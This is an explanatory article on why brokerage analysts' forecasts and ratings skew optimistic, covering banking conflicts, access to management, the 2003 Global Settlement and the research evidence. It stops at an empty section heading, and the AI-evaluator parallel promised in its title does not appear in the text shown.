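# Sell-side analyst optimism, access to management and the 2003 Global Settlement, with the parallel to AI evaluators

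## What brokerage analysts do and who pays for it

A sell-side analyst works for a brokerage firm or an investment bank, studies publicly traded companies, and publishes forecasts and ratings of them for the firm's clients. The work is called sell-side because it helps the firm sell investment ideas. The investors who trade on the research, such as mutual funds, insurers and pension funds, make up the buy side. Few people outside finance could have named an analyst until the late 1990s, when the US stock market boomed and some analysts became television celebrities. The market crashed in 2000, and regulators began asking why so few analysts had warned anyone. In 2003 ten of the largest US investment banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that their bankers had influenced the research.

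An analyst judges a company (the issuer) whose managers know far more about it than the analyst does and can decline to talk. The issuer may also be a customer of the analyst's employer, or one the employer hopes to win.

### What an analyst publishes and who reads it

Orcutt (2003), who worked at an investment bank before teaching law, describes an analyst's routine in *Investor Skepticism v. Investor Confidence*. An analyst usually specializes in one industry and follows only ten to fifteen stocks in it, because a detailed report on each takes so long to write and update. The analyst reads each company's regulatory filings, meets its executives, talks to its suppliers and customers, and builds a financial model. The report has pages of argument and a few numbers that a hurried reader can pick out.

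An analyst's earnings forecast is an estimate of a company's earnings per share (its profit divided by the number of its shares) for a particular quarter or year. A long-term growth forecast is the yearly rate at which the analyst expects earnings to grow over a longer period, often five years. A price target is the share price the analyst expects, usually within six to twelve months. The recommendation sums up the analyst's view of the stock as buy, hold or sell.

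In practice the terms were much less clear than that. Unger (2001), the acting chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, told Congress in *Conflicts of Interest Faced by Brokerage Firms and Their Research Analysts* that firms used terms such as "accumulate", "long-term buy" and "market perform" without defining them. Many firms wrote "hold" when they meant sell, according to Orcutt. In the figures Orcutt reproduces for 1996 to 2001, 67 percent of ratings were buy or strong buy and 3 percent were sell or strong sell. Selective coverage, rather than dishonesty, may explain part of this imbalance. Analysts covered fewer than 6,000 of the more than 14,000 publicly traded US stocks, and they tended to take up companies they liked and drop the others without ever rating them a sell.

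Reports go first to the brokerage's clients, but their contents quickly reach the wider market. Professional investors read them selectively. A buy-side analyst may follow thirty or forty stocks, too many to study each from scratch, so they use the details in the reports and draw their own conclusions. "We rely on Wall Street research for its information, not its judgments," the head of research at the money manager Northern Trust said in Institutional Investor's *promises promises*, a magazine feature written as the scandal unfolded. Individual investors, many of them buying shares for the first time, had less reason to know that they should ignore the ratings.

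### Who paid for free research

The SEC's investor guide *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations* points out that brokerage firms usually do not charge for their reports. For a long time, trading commissions covered the cost. Institutional Investor dates modern research to 1959, when Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette began offering institutions in-depth reports on a few companies. The firm asked the institutions to pay by sending its trading desk orders for any stock, including ones it had never written about. Commission rates were fixed, so brokers could not undercut each other and used free research to attract customers.

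On May 1, 1975, the government ended fixed commissions. The rate fell from 25 cents or more a share to about a nickel by the early 2000s. The commission on an order for 100,000 shares therefore fell from at least $25,000 to about $5,000, while brokerages had the same analysts to pay. No group of investors, large or small, would pay enough to make research profitable on its own.

Investment banking made up the shortfall. A bank that underwrites a share offering buys the new shares from the company at a discount, sells them to the public and keeps the difference. For an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, Orcutt puts the typical discount at 7 percent, or $7 million on a $100 million offering. Banks almost never accepted a smaller discount to win a deal. They competed on reputation and service, and in the 1990s the promise of coverage by a well-known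 analyst became a large part of their pitch.

A bank could earn far more from the business that followed an IPO than from the IPO itself. Salomon Smith Barney earned nearly $10 million for leading the 1996 IPO of McLeodUSA, a telecommunications company. Over roughly the next five years, it led eight more fund-raisings for the company and collected almost $100 million. Orcutt writes that people in the industry took for granted that a bank had no chance at such work without a positive rating on the company.

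By the time of the Institutional Investor feature, banking was covering a third to a half of research budgets at the major firms, which gave the research away. Research managers put the cost of a global operation at the biggest houses at $500 million to $1 billion a year. These are round numbers, but if both figures hold, bankers were contributing about $170 million to $500 million a year at each of those houses. *Security Analyst Independence* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2004) cites a smaller estimate for 2003, in which the eight largest departments together spent $1.7 billion on research on US stocks, or a little over $200 million each. That estimate leaves out research on foreign stocks.

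Commissions still mattered, and they gave analysts a separate reason to be optimistic. Brokers believed that favorable ratings produced more trading, because any client can act on a "buy" but only clients who own the stock or are willing to bet against it can act on a "sell". They may have been wrong, since Orcutt cites a study that found that trading also jumped substantially after new sell ratings.

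### Dependence for information, dependence for business

Analysts depend on an issuer's managers for information. Unger told Congress that issuers may threaten to cut off an analyst's access to management after a negative report, and that the threat could lead the analyst to write a more favorable report than the analysis supports. Any analyst who relies on conversations with executives is exposed to this pressure, including one whose employer does no investment banking.

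The hope of banking business can also influence analysts through their pay, because their employer wants a role in the issuer's next share offering. In the late 1990s, bonuses commonly made up half or more of a year's pay on Wall Street. Orcutt writes that analysts' bonuses depended mostly on their standing with investors and on the banking fees they helped bring in. Seven of the nine firms that SEC staff examined for Unger's testimony reported that investment bankers had a say in analysts' bonuses. At one firm, the head of investment banking set the bonus pool for the whole research department. No firm reported that its bankers had the authority to stop a downgrade, but they may not have needed it given their influence over pay.

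The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A firm can keep its bankers away from its analysts and stop paying analysts for deals. But it cannot make an issuer's chief executive talk to them, so Unger listed pressure from issuers among the things largely outside a firm's control. A rule about what executives may tell analysts does not change how a firm sets analysts' bonuses.

The two motives for optimism, keeping access to management and winning banking business, are hard to separate in the data. A flattering report may please both the executive who grants the meetings and the executive who hires the bank, who may well be the same person. Someone who finds that a report was too optimistic cannot tell from the report why it was.

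Neither dependence guarantees a biased report, because analysts also have careers to protect. Francis and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Mikhail, Walther and Willis, which found that analysts who were less accurate than their peers changed employers more often. The same study found no relationship between job changes and bias. Inaccuracy therefore seems to have hurt analysts' careers, but there is no sign of an extra penalty for errors that were optimistic.

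### Checking a forecast, and failing to check a rating

Researchers measure the tilt in earnings forecasts with a simple ratio:

*forecast bias = (forecast earnings per share − actual earnings per share) ÷ share price*

Suppose a share trades at $40 and an analyst forecasts earnings of $2.10 a share for the year. The company later reports $1.90. The forecast was 20 cents too high, and 0.20 ÷ 40 is 0.005, or 0.5 percent of the share price. Another analyst had forecast $1.85, which was 5 cents too low, or −0.125 percent. Averaged over the two, the bias is about +0.19 percent. A positive number means optimism and a negative one pessimism. (Some studies subtract the other way round, which flips the signs.)

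Dividing the forecast error by the share price lets a researcher combine companies of different sizes. Dividing by earnings would too, but the result can be very large when earnings are close to zero. If an analyst forecasts a profit of 2 cents a share and the company loses 5 cents, the error is 350 percent of the forecast but only 0.7 percent of a $10 share price. Francis and colleagues use the price from ten trading days before the forecast, so that the market's reaction to the forecast cannot affect the measure.

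If analysts processed information sensibly and reported honestly, their forecasts should be too high about as often as too low. Francis and colleagues computed the errors of 940,014 forecasts of current-year earnings from 1980 to 2002. About 69 percent were too high, and the average overshoot was 2.48 percent of the share price, or roughly a dollar on the $40 share.

A minority of very large misses, mostly at companies that reported losses, pulls that average upward. In another study that Francis and colleagues review, covering 1985 to 1998, Abarbanell and Lehavy found that the mean error was optimistic but the median was exactly zero, with 48 percent of forecasts too low and 40 percent too high. Analysts also often leave one-off charges out of their forecasts, so researchers who compare those forecasts with reported earnings that include the charges will count some of the difference as optimism.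 Most of the research still finds optimism on average, but its size depends a good deal on how researchers treat the extreme cases.

An earnings forecast specifies a quantity and a period, so it can be compared with the company's reported result. The company calculates that result under common accounting rules, an outside auditor checks it, and the company publishes it on a date the analyst does not choose. A recommendation is harder to test because it usually specifies no particular return or precise deadline.

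Francis and colleagues give the example of an analyst who rates a $20 stock a buy, with a price target of $25. Six months later the stock is at $18, and both the rating and the target look too optimistic. After twelve months it is at $27, so the rating looks right and the target too low. A buy rating has no set date on which to judge it, and movements in the whole market make it even harder to judge. So an analyst who wants to please an issuer risks less embarrassment with a generous rating than with an inflated forecast of next quarter's earnings.

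### Timeline

- **2000:** On August 10 the SEC approved Regulation FD, which forbids issuers to give important news to market professionals before the public has it, and announced the vote in *Commission Votes to End Selective Disclosure* (2000). The rule took effect on October 23.
- **2002:** On May 10 the SEC approved new rules on analysts' conflicts of interest from the New York Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), an industry body that regulated brokers, in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Order Approving Proposed Rule Changes* (2002). The NASD's version is Rule 2711.
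- **2003:** On April 28 regulators announced the Global Settlement with ten investment banks, in *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003). Two more banks joined in 2004.
- **2025:** On December 5 the SEC consented to end the settlement's remaining restrictions on the banks. In *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) it pointed to Rule 2241, which the NASD's successor, FINRA, had adopted in 2015. On December 16 a federal judge granted the request in the Morgan Stanley case, according to NYU's *Morgan Stanley & Co. Incorporated*, an entry in a database of enforcement actions.

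## Biased forecasts as a way to keep access to management

A company's own results expose an inflated earnings forecast within months, which can hurt an analyst's reputation for accuracy. Lim (2001), in *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias*, argued that even an analyst who wants to be accurate may rationally add some upward bias, because executives share more with analysts whose forecasts please them, and what the analyst learns can remove more error than the bias adds.

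### How a biased forecast can be more accurate

Lim assumes that the analyst wants the smallest expected squared error, which is the average of (forecast − actual earnings)². Suppose the analyst works out an honest best estimate and then adds b cents to it. The published forecast now misses for two reasons. It is b cents too high every time, and the honest estimate underneath has errors of its own, which average zero and have a variance of σ². Squaring the whole miss gives b², the square of the honest error, and a cross term of 2b times the honest error. The cross term averages zero because the honest errors do, which leaves

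*expected squared error = b² + σ²*

If σ² were a fixed number, the best choice would be b = 0. But in Lim's model executives give more help to an analyst who flatters the company, so σ² falls as b rises, and the analyst's problem becomes

*choose b to minimize b² + σ²(b)*

A very small bias b adds almost nothing to the forecast's squared error, because the square of a small number is tiny, while even the first cent of bias gets the analyst some extra information. So the best b is above zero whenever the company rewards flattery at all.

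The numbers in this example are invented. Earnings are in cents per share, and σ² = 100 − 8b for any b up to 10.

| Bias b (cents) | b² | σ² = 100 − 8b | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| 4 | 16 | 68 | 84 |
| 6 | 36 | 52 | 88 |
| 8 | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 120 |

The first cent of bias adds 1 to the squared error and removes 8. The fifth cent would add 9 and remove only 8, so the analyst stops at 4 cents. The forecast is now 4 cents too high on average, but its typical miss, which is the square root of the last column, has fallen modestly from 10 cents to about 9.2.

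Krause (2024), in *Financial analyst access to company information*, a set of teaching slides, adds what the analyst already knew before talking to the company. Write σ_P² for that initial uncertainty about the outcome, and σ_ε² for the noise in what the analyst hears from management. The best bias is then

*b = ½ × (fall in σ_ε² per unit of bias) × (σ_P² ÷ (σ_P² + σ_ε²))²*

The last factor is close to zero when the analyst could have predicted the result without any help, and approaches one when the initial uncertainty is large. Flattery should therefore be worth more at companies whose earnings are hard to predict. (Krause's slides list the opposite effect, that more uncertainty lowers the bias. That does not follow from the formula if companies reward flattery at the same rate.)

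The argument doesn't explain what the company gains from a biased forecast. A reader who knows that the analyst always adds 4 cents can subtract them, leaving a variance of 68, which is lower than the 100 from an honest analyst. But if every reader did this, the bias would not affect the share price, and executives would have no reason to reward it with access. The exchange seems to need some investors who take the forecast at face value.

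### Optimism at a firm with no banking clients

In 1993 Jennifer Francis and Donna Philbrick studied whether analysts at Value Line biased their forecasts to keep access to management. Value Line suited the study because it published research but did no investment banking or brokerage. Its stock rankings also helped, Francis and colleagues explain in their later review, because the analyst who wrote the earnings forecast had no say in them. A formula ranked each of about 1,700 stocks from 1 (expected to perform best) to 5 (worst). A bad rank gave the company's managers something to dislike, and the analyst could make up for it only with the forecast.

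Francis and Philbrick found that, in reports from 1987 to 1989, forecasts were more optimistic for stocks ranked "sell" than for those ranked "hold", and more optimistic for "hold" than for "buy". The order was the same whether they measured the forecast errors in cents or divided them by the share price or the forecast. They also concluded that the pattern was not caused by analysts being slow to take in news.

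The ranking formula may be a weakness, though. It drew on recent earnings growth and surprises, so many badly ranked companies were presumably in decline, and forecasts for declining companies tend to be too high whatever the analyst intends. Eames, Glover and Kennedy (2002) found a similar problem in about 35,000 forecasts by brokerage analysts from 1988 to 1996. Forecasts were again more optimistic where the recommendation was worse, but among companies with similar reported earnings the relationship reversed, and analysts with unfavorable recommendations made less optimistic forecasts. This doesn't refute the Value Line result, because brokerage analysts choose their own recommendations and can use those to please managers instead.

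### Companies whose earnings are hard to predict

Das, Levine and Sivaramakrishnan (1998) tested the prediction that analysts will be most optimistic when they most need help from management. They measured the predictability of a company's earnings by the past variability of those earnings, by past earnings together with market returns, and by Value Line's own predictability score. On all three measures, Value Line's forecasts were more optimistic for companies with less predictable earnings. Lim found the same in brokerage analysts' quarterly forecasts from 1984 to 1996.

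This result has held up the worst. Eames and Glover (2017), in *Earnings Predictability And Broker-Analysts' Earnings Forecast Bias*, reran Lim's regression and reproduced the finding for Lim's own years, but found no significant relationship in later data, up to 2007. They also doubted Lim's measure of unpredictability, the part of a share's weekly price movements that the overall market could not explain. A share can swing for reasons that have little to do with uncertainty about next quarter's earnings. When they used Value Line's score instead, or controlled for the level of earnings, unpredictable companies had more *pessimistic* forecasts, most clearly in samples that included years after 1996.

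The control for earnings matters because companies with extreme results are also the least predictable. When a company has an unexpectedly terrible quarter, even honest forecasts turn out far too high, so a sample with many such companies will show optimism and unpredictability together even if no analyst was trying to please management. A reasonable objection to this control is that actual earnings are part of the forecast error, so holding them fixed uses one component of the error to explain the error itself. Eames and Glover therefore also tried controlling for the earnings that analysts had forecast, which were known beforehand, and the association with pessimism remained.

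Eames and Glover, like Lim, see analysts as dependent on management. In their interpretation, analysts have little other information when earnings are hard to predict, so they follow the company's guidance more closely. Eames and Glover disagree with Lim about whether managers want forecasts to be too high or too low.

### Why managers want a low forecast just before results

Suppose a company is on course to earn $2.00 a share. In January an analyst forecasts $2.10. By the following January, shortly before the results come out, the analyst has cut the forecast to $1.98. The company then reports $2.00 and "beats expectations" by 2 cents, although it earned 10 cents less than the analyst first predicted.

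*The Walkdown to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2001 working paper, published in a journal in 2004) explained why executives would like this sequence. It drew on research showing that share prices fall more when a company misses the latest forecast than they rise when it beats the forecast by the same amount, and that investors reward a beat regardless of how the forecast reached that level. Executives are also most likely to sell shares just after results. By 1997 about 80 percent of companies had formal blackout periods, which typically stopped insiders from trading in the two months or so before an announcement. Companies also tend to issue new shares in the weeks after one. A high forecast early in the year supports the share price, and a low one at the end is easier to beat just before executives are free to sell.

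Richardson and his coauthors tracked forecasts of annual earnings from 1983 to 1998, monthly over the year before each announcement. Twelve months out, the median forecast was too high by 0.28 percent of the share price, or about 8 cents on a $30 share. Analysts became less optimistic as the announcement approached, but the typical forecast ended up too low only from 1992 on. In the last month before results in 1995–1998, the share of companies whose median forecast was too low exceeded the share whose median forecast was too high by 22 percentage points. The typical shortfall was only about 1.5 cents on a $30 share, but that is enough for a company to beat the forecast.

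The timing fits executives' incentives. They received far more stock options in the 1990s than in the 1980s, and in May 1991 the SEC in effect dropped a rule that had made them hold shares for six months after exercising an option. The comparison between companies is more persuasive, because a change over time could have many causes. The switch from high to low forecasts was more common at companies where insiders were net sellers of shares after the announcement.

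### What analysts gained from the pattern

Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, tested whether analysts who issued forecasts that suited management got anything in return. They checked whether each analyst's first and last forecasts of a company's annual earnings were above the reported result. Their main sample had 228,904 observations, each covering one analyst, one company and one year, from January 1983 to June 2000, shortly before Regulation FD took effect. For each company, they ranked the analysts by the accuracy of their last forecast on a scale from 0 to 100.

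Analysts whose forecasts began too high and ended too low were the most accurate, scoring about 6.5 points higher than the others after allowing for factors such as experience and how late they made the forecast. For a company with 21 analysts, which was typical, 6.5 points is a little more than one place in the ranking. Analysts whose forecasts stayed too high were less accurate than the small group who moved from too low to too high, and those whose forecasts stayed too low were no more accurate than that group. This fits poorly with the simplest reading of Lim's model, in which optimism alone should have improved accuracy.

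Analysts who made more use of the high-then-low pattern were also less likely to lose their jobs. Ke and Yu counted analysts as fired if they disappeared from the forecast database or moved from a large brokerage to a small one, which happened to about 15 percent of them a year. An increase of one standard deviation in an analyst's use of the pattern went with a fall of about 1 percentage point in that rate. The same increase in accuracy went with a fall of 3.9 points, so accuracy was much more strongly linked to keeping a job. The measure is rough, because nearly all of the "fired" analysts had disappeared from the database, and some of them must have left for better jobs.

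Several other results favor the access explanation. The benefits also appeared at brokerages that did no investment banking, so banking fees cannot fully explain them. They were larger at companies with heavy insider selling, and mostly larger where earnings were hard to forecast, though these differences weakened when Ke and Yu compared the four patterns separately. The result held when they controlled for the accuracy of the first forecast, which makes it less likely that these analysts were just better at their jobs.

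Ke and Yu also considered why some analysts did not use this pattern. Some may have had scruples, and executives with no shares to sell had less reason to bargain. If an executive gave every cooperative analyst the same information, none would have an advantage over the others. Executives therefore had more reason to favor analysts whom investors listened to. The analysts who used the pattern were more experienced, worked at larger firms, and more often appeared in Institutional Investor's annual list of star analysts.

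An analyst could still take the information and publish an honest final forecast. Ke and Yu assume that frequent dealings with the company prevent this, because an analyst who cheats once can expect less help next year. That seems plausible, but their data include neither the promise nor the help. An analyst whom executives liked for some other reason would also learn that an early forecast was too high, cut it, and end up with a forecast close to the result.

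Other evidence suggests that private help from management was worth less to analysts than the argument requires. Huang, Willis and Zang (2004) studied more than 500,000 forecasts from 1985 to 1997. According to Francis and colleagues, the study found that analysts became more accurate about a company after issuing markedly unfavorable reports on it, and less accurate after issuing favorable ones. Cotter, Tuna and Wysocki found that about 75 percent of analysts' forecasting activity between 1993 and 2001 came within three days of a public earnings announcement or a public forecast by management. Much of what analysts learned from management was therefore public.

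These records cannot isolate how an analyst's relationship with management affects forecasts. An experiment could in principle do so by giving analysts the same facts and varying only that relationship. *Relationship Incentives and the Optimistic/Pessimistic Pattern in Analysts' Forecasts* (Libby, Hunton and colleagues, 2008) reported such an experiment with 81 experienced analysts from two brokerage firms. It described forecasts that were optimistic early in the quarter and pessimistic late in it, and attributed the pattern partly to analysts' wish to stay on good terms with management.

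The journal retracted the article in September 2015, and it should carry no weight as evidence. According to the *Retraction Statement* (2015), James Hunton had gathered the data, and his university had found that he committed scientific misconduct in two other articles without his coauthors' knowledge. The three coauthors asked for the retraction because they could no longer confirm that the data were valid. Hunton maintained through a lawyer that the data were valid, but said nobody could verify them because the firm they came from no longer existed. Later papers had cited the experiment as support for the access explanation, so readers will still come across it in the literature.

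The pattern does not depend on the experiment, and parts of it have continued since. *Are All Experts Equally Good?* (2018) describes how forecasts shifted over three to four decades from slightly optimistic to low enough that a large majority of companies beat them. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) found that about 460,000 forecasts for US companies from 2012 to 2019 were still too high on average, though the error shrank as the announcement approached. Both findings can be true because a few forecasts that are far too high can raise the average even when the typical forecast is too low.

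### Explanations that need no favors

Forecasts can also be too optimistic on average when analysts publish exactly what they believe. McNichols and O'Brien (1997) pointed to analysts' choice of which companies to cover. Suppose five honest analysts expect a company to earn $1.80, $1.90, $2.00, $2.10 and $2.20 a share, and it goes on to earn $2.00. Their average is right. If the two most pessimistic analysts drop the company before publishing, the remaining forecasts average $2.10, even though each one is honest.

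This surely explains some of the optimism, but not why the remaining analysts' forecasts are too low by the end of the year. It also partly overlaps with the access motive, since an analyst may drop a company to avoid angering its managers by publishing a negative opinion.

Gu and Wu (2003) offered a statistical explanation for optimistic forecasts. Companies' earnings are skewed, because a few very bad results are not matched by equally large successes. Suppose a company has an 80 percent chance of earning $2.10 a share and a 20 percent chance of earning $1.60. Its mean result is $2.00 and its median is $2.10. A forecast of $2.10 is exactly right four times in five and 50 cents too high otherwise, so it misses by 10 cents on average. A forecast of $2.00 misses by 16 cents on average. An analyst who wants the smallest average miss should therefore forecast $2.10, and over many years those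 forecasts will exceed earnings by an average of 10 cents.

The skewness explanation differs from Lim's in what the analyst tries to minimize. Lim's analysts try to minimize the squared error, which gives rare disasters a lot of weight, so without a reward for flattery they would forecast the average of $2.00. Peel, Pope and Clatworthy (2012), in *Are analysts' loss functions asymmetric?*, describe the skewness explanation as resting on a symmetric, linear penalty, in which a miss of a given size is equally bad in either direction. If forecasting too low is worse for an analyst than forecasting too high, or the reverse, the best forecast shifts again.

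Skewness can account for Abarbanell and Lehavy's finding of an optimistic mean error and a median of zero. It is harder to reconcile with the forecasts that Richardson and his coauthors tracked. Analysts who forecast the median should be too low about as often as too high in every month. But the median forecast was about 8 cents too high a year ahead and, from 1992, slightly too low by the end of the forecast period.

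The third group of honest explanations concerns errors of judgment. Analysts tend to revise too little after news, and Francis and colleagues note that this underreaction mostly follows bad news. An analyst who is slow to absorb bad news will be too optimistic early in the year and less so later, even without trying to please anyone. Glover's study with Eames and Kennedy found that forecasts leaned toward the analyst's own recommendation. Glover thought that most analysts did this unintentionally, according to Brigham Young University (BYU), where he teaches.

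Overconfidence is another possible explanation for analysts' optimism. Taipliadis (2025) found that analysts forecasting US companies' revenues gave too much weight to private information and too little to public information. But an analyst who trusts private hints too much will be too optimistic after a good hint and too pessimistic after a bad one. Overconfidence would therefore produce optimism on average only with a further assumption, such as that executives pass on more good news than bad. The bias would then still come from the analyst's dependence on management, but without deliberate flattery.

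More than one of these explanations can be true. When Francis and colleagues tested incentives at the analyst's employer, selective coverage and slow reactions together, each still had some effect, although the effect of underwriting shrank. All of these effects weakened between 1980 and 1996.

### When investors could check the filings

If some of the bias is deliberate, analysts should bias their forecasts less when they are more likely to be caught. Guedj and Bouchaud found weak evidence of this in *Experts' earning forecasts*, where the bias was smaller for large companies. They guessed that more people follow those companies' results and that analysts are under more pressure to get them right. But large companies differ from small ones in many other ways. A better test would compare similar companies after forecasts became easier to check at only some of them.

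In *Do Corporate Disclosures Constrain Strategic Analyst Behavior?*, Chang, Ljungqvist and Tseng (2020) used the introduction of EDGAR, the SEC's electronic filing system, to test whether disclosure constrains strategic behavior by analysts. Until then, companies mailed their annual and quarterly reports to the SEC on paper. Investors could read them in three public rooms, in Chicago, New York and Washington, or pay a commercial service for copies. Ford's annual report for 1994 would have cost $145 in page charges from one service. The SEC moved companies to electronic filing in ten waves between April 1993 and May 1996, and from January 1994 anyone could read the electronic filings online for free.

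Chang and colleagues treat the order of the waves as random among companies of similar size, because an SEC official told them that only size determined a company's wave. They compare the change in forecasts for companies whose filings had just gone online with the change over the same months for similar companies whose filings were not yet online. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all companies at once, including the general move toward lower forecasts in the 1990s.

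Once a company's filings were online, analysts' forecasts for it became less optimistic and more accurate. Fewer analysts covered it, but the departure of optimists can't fully explain the change, because it also appeared when Chang and colleagues followed the same analyst on the same company. They found no sign that the companies' business or the content of their filings had changed, or that analysts were forecasting better because they themselves could now read the filings. Many brokerages probably had paid subscriptions already. Chang and colleagues concluded that analysts became more careful because investors could check their work.

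The fall in optimism after filings went on EDGAR is the best evidence in this literature that part of the optimism was strategic, because slow reactions and skewed earnings don't explain why analysts would change their forecasts when other people gain access to a filing. It does not show the purpose of the strategy. The effect was larger among analysts who served individual investors, the readers least likely to have paid for filings before. It was also larger among affiliated analysts, whose employers did investment-banking work for the company, so some of the optimism that EDGAR restrained was probably meant to win or keep banking fees.

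## Underwriting business and favorable stock ratings

The simplest way to test for the influence of banking fees is to compare an affiliated analyst with an unaffiliated one who covers the same company at the same time. Both depend on the same managers for information, so any wish to keep access should affect them about equally. If the affiliated analyst is still more favorable, the banking relationship is probably part of the reason.

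### Two analysts, one company

Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, made this comparison for seasoned offerings, in which an already listed company sells more shares. They took the last rating that the lead underwriter's analyst published before each offering between 1989 and 1994, and paired it with an unaffiliated analyst's rating of the same company issued within 60 days of the first.

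On a scale from 1 (strong buy) to 5 (strong sell), the underwriters' analysts averaged 1.74 and unaffiliated analysts averaged 2.10. Most of the difference was in hold and sell ratings. Unaffiliated analysts rated 33 percent of the companies a hold and about 6 percent a sell or strong sell, while the underwriters' analysts rated 19.5 percent a hold and less than 1 percent a sell.

Yet the two groups' earnings forecasts were almost the same. For the current year, they averaged 7.04 and 7.09 percent of the share price, or $2.82 and $2.84 on a $40 share. Their forecasts of long-term growth differed slightly, at 21.3 and 20.7 percent a year. The underwriters' analysts were therefore most generous in their ratings, which readers would have the most trouble proving wrong.

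An innocent explanation is also possible, since a company may hire the bank whose analyst already likes it best. Analysts who agree about next year's earnings can still disagree about what the company is worth. To separate the two explanations, Lin and McNichols measured share price changes in the three days around new ratings issued after the offering. Relative to companies of similar size, shares fell about 0.7 percent around a hold from an unaffiliated analyst and about 2.8 percent around a hold from the lead underwriter's analyst. Buy ratings from the two groups had similar effects. If the innocent explanation were the whole story, investors should have discounted the underwriters' buy ratings too. Investors seem instead to have believed that the underwriters' analysts were more likely to write "hold" when they meant "sell."

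### How the underwriters' picks performed

Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. They found 214 new buy ratings in the year after these IPOs, 112 of them from the lead underwriters' analysts. The table gives average returns relative to companies of similar size.

| Period | Underwriter's analyst said buy | Another analyst said buy |
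|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the rating | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around the rating | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| One year from the rating | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had been falling, which is when a client would most want help. Investors may have been somewhat skeptical of these ratings, although the difference in the three-day returns could be due to chance. Any skepticism was insufficient, because the gap in returns reached 18 percentage points within a year.

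Michaely and Womack checked whether the banks that underwrote these companies just had worse analysts by comparing recommendations from the same bank. At 12 of 14 banks, the newly public companies that the bank recommended did better when another bank had underwritten them.

This doesn't rule out honest mistakes, and Michaely and Womack mention two ways they could arise. The bank that wins an IPO may be the one that most overestimates the company, just as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimates the prize. Analysts who have spent months helping to sell a company may also become attached to it.

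Lin and McNichols found no such gap after seasoned offerings. Investors who followed the underwriters' ratings did about as well as those who followed other analysts' ratings. The disagreement may come partly from method, because Lin and McNichols stopped counting returns when an analyst changed or dropped a rating, while Michaely and Womack kept counting for the full year. Investors also know more about a company that has been listed for some time, so an underwriter's analyst has less room to mislead them.

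Spindler (2006), in *Conflict or Credibility*, argues that conflicted research helped the markets. The liability rules for share offerings make it costly for a company to communicate good inside information, and a favorable report from its bank could credibly signal that information. One of Lin and McNichols's results fits this argument. In the second year after an offering, investors reacted more strongly to a strong buy from the lead underwriter's analyst than to one from anyone else. But the underwriters' picks among newly public companies did much worse than other analysts' picks, and they should have done better if inside information were the main reason for the favorable ratings.

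### Growth forecasts around share offerings

A five-year growth forecast can be checked against actual earnings, but few readers will still be checking after five years. *The Relation Between Analysts' Forecasts of Long-Term Earnings Growth and Stock Price* (Dechow, Hutton and Sloan, 2000) makes this comparison for 1,179 share offerings from 1981 to 1990. On average, analysts forecast earnings growth of 16.2 percent a year, but actual growth was 5.7 percent. After five years, a company that began with earnings of $1.00 a share would have earned about $2.12 a share at the forecast rate and about $1.32 at the actual rate.

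Lead underwriters' analysts overestimated growth by 14.4 percentage points a year and unaffiliated analysts by 10.3. Affiliated analysts also forecast 6.5 percentage points more growth a year for each additional 1 percent of the offering's value that the lead bank received in fees. Company size, rather than the fee itself, could explain this relationship, because small companies tend to pay higher percentage fees and to receive higher growth forecasts.

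Company size may also explain much of the four-point gap between the two groups. When Lin and McNichols compared forecasts for the same company, the gap was only about half a point. They suspected that Dechow and colleagues found a larger gap because affiliated analysts covered more small, fast-growing companies.

The unaffiliated analysts' error of 10 points a year is perhaps more striking than the gap. Many of their employers were also investment banks, and Agrawal and Chen (2008) point out in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* that a bank may hope to win business from a company that is not yet a client. Comparisons between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts therefore measure only the extra optimism that comes with an existing relationship, and miss any optimism that comes from hoping for a first deal.

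### Telling enthusiasm from strategy

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?*, compared analysts' stock ratings with their earnings forecasts to distinguish sincere optimism from a wish to please managers. An analyst who really likes a company should be optimistic in both. An analyst who wants to please the company's managers has a reason to give a high rating but, shortly before results, a forecast low enough for the company to beat, because managers like both.

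Suppose other analysts on average rate a stock a buy and expect earnings of $2.00 a share. A sincerely optimistic analyst and a strategic one might both publish a strong buy, the first with a forecast of $2.05 and the second with a forecast of $1.97.

Ratings and earnings forecasts also have different audiences. Malmendier and Shanthikumar used trades under $20,000 as a proxy for individual investors and trades over $50,000 as a proxy for institutions. Small traders took ratings literally, while large traders discounted them, especially those from affiliated analysts. When an analyst raised or cut an earnings forecast, large traders bought or sold accordingly, while small traders bought in both cases. An inflated rating could therefore attract individual investors without fooling the institutions, whose opinion mattered more to an analyst's reputation.

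For the main test, they took earnings forecasts that analysts issued for companies that had recently sold shares, in the last 80 days before annual results. They measured how far each forecast was above or below the average of other forecasts, and did the same for the analyst's current rating of the company. Among unaffiliated analysts, the two measures had no clear relationship. Among affiliated analysts, those with the most favorable ratings had the most pessimistic forecasts. The pattern also held among analysts who were affiliated with some of the companies they covered and not with others, so it doesn't just reflect a difference between two groups of analysts.

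Sincere optimism can't easily explain a negative relationship in this test, but a positive one would not have shown that analysts were sincere, because strategic analysts also have real opinions.

A possible weakness is that only about a quarter of the forecasts came with a new rating on the same day. Analysts who cut a forecast after bad news but were slow to reconsider the rating would produce the same pattern without any strategy. But ordinary slowness should have delayed upgrades as well as downgrades, and affiliated analysts waited 68 days longer than unaffiliated analysts to downgrade a stock but only 8 days longer to upgrade one. They also updated their earnings forecasts almost as quickly as unaffiliated analysts did.

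### Analysts at lending banks

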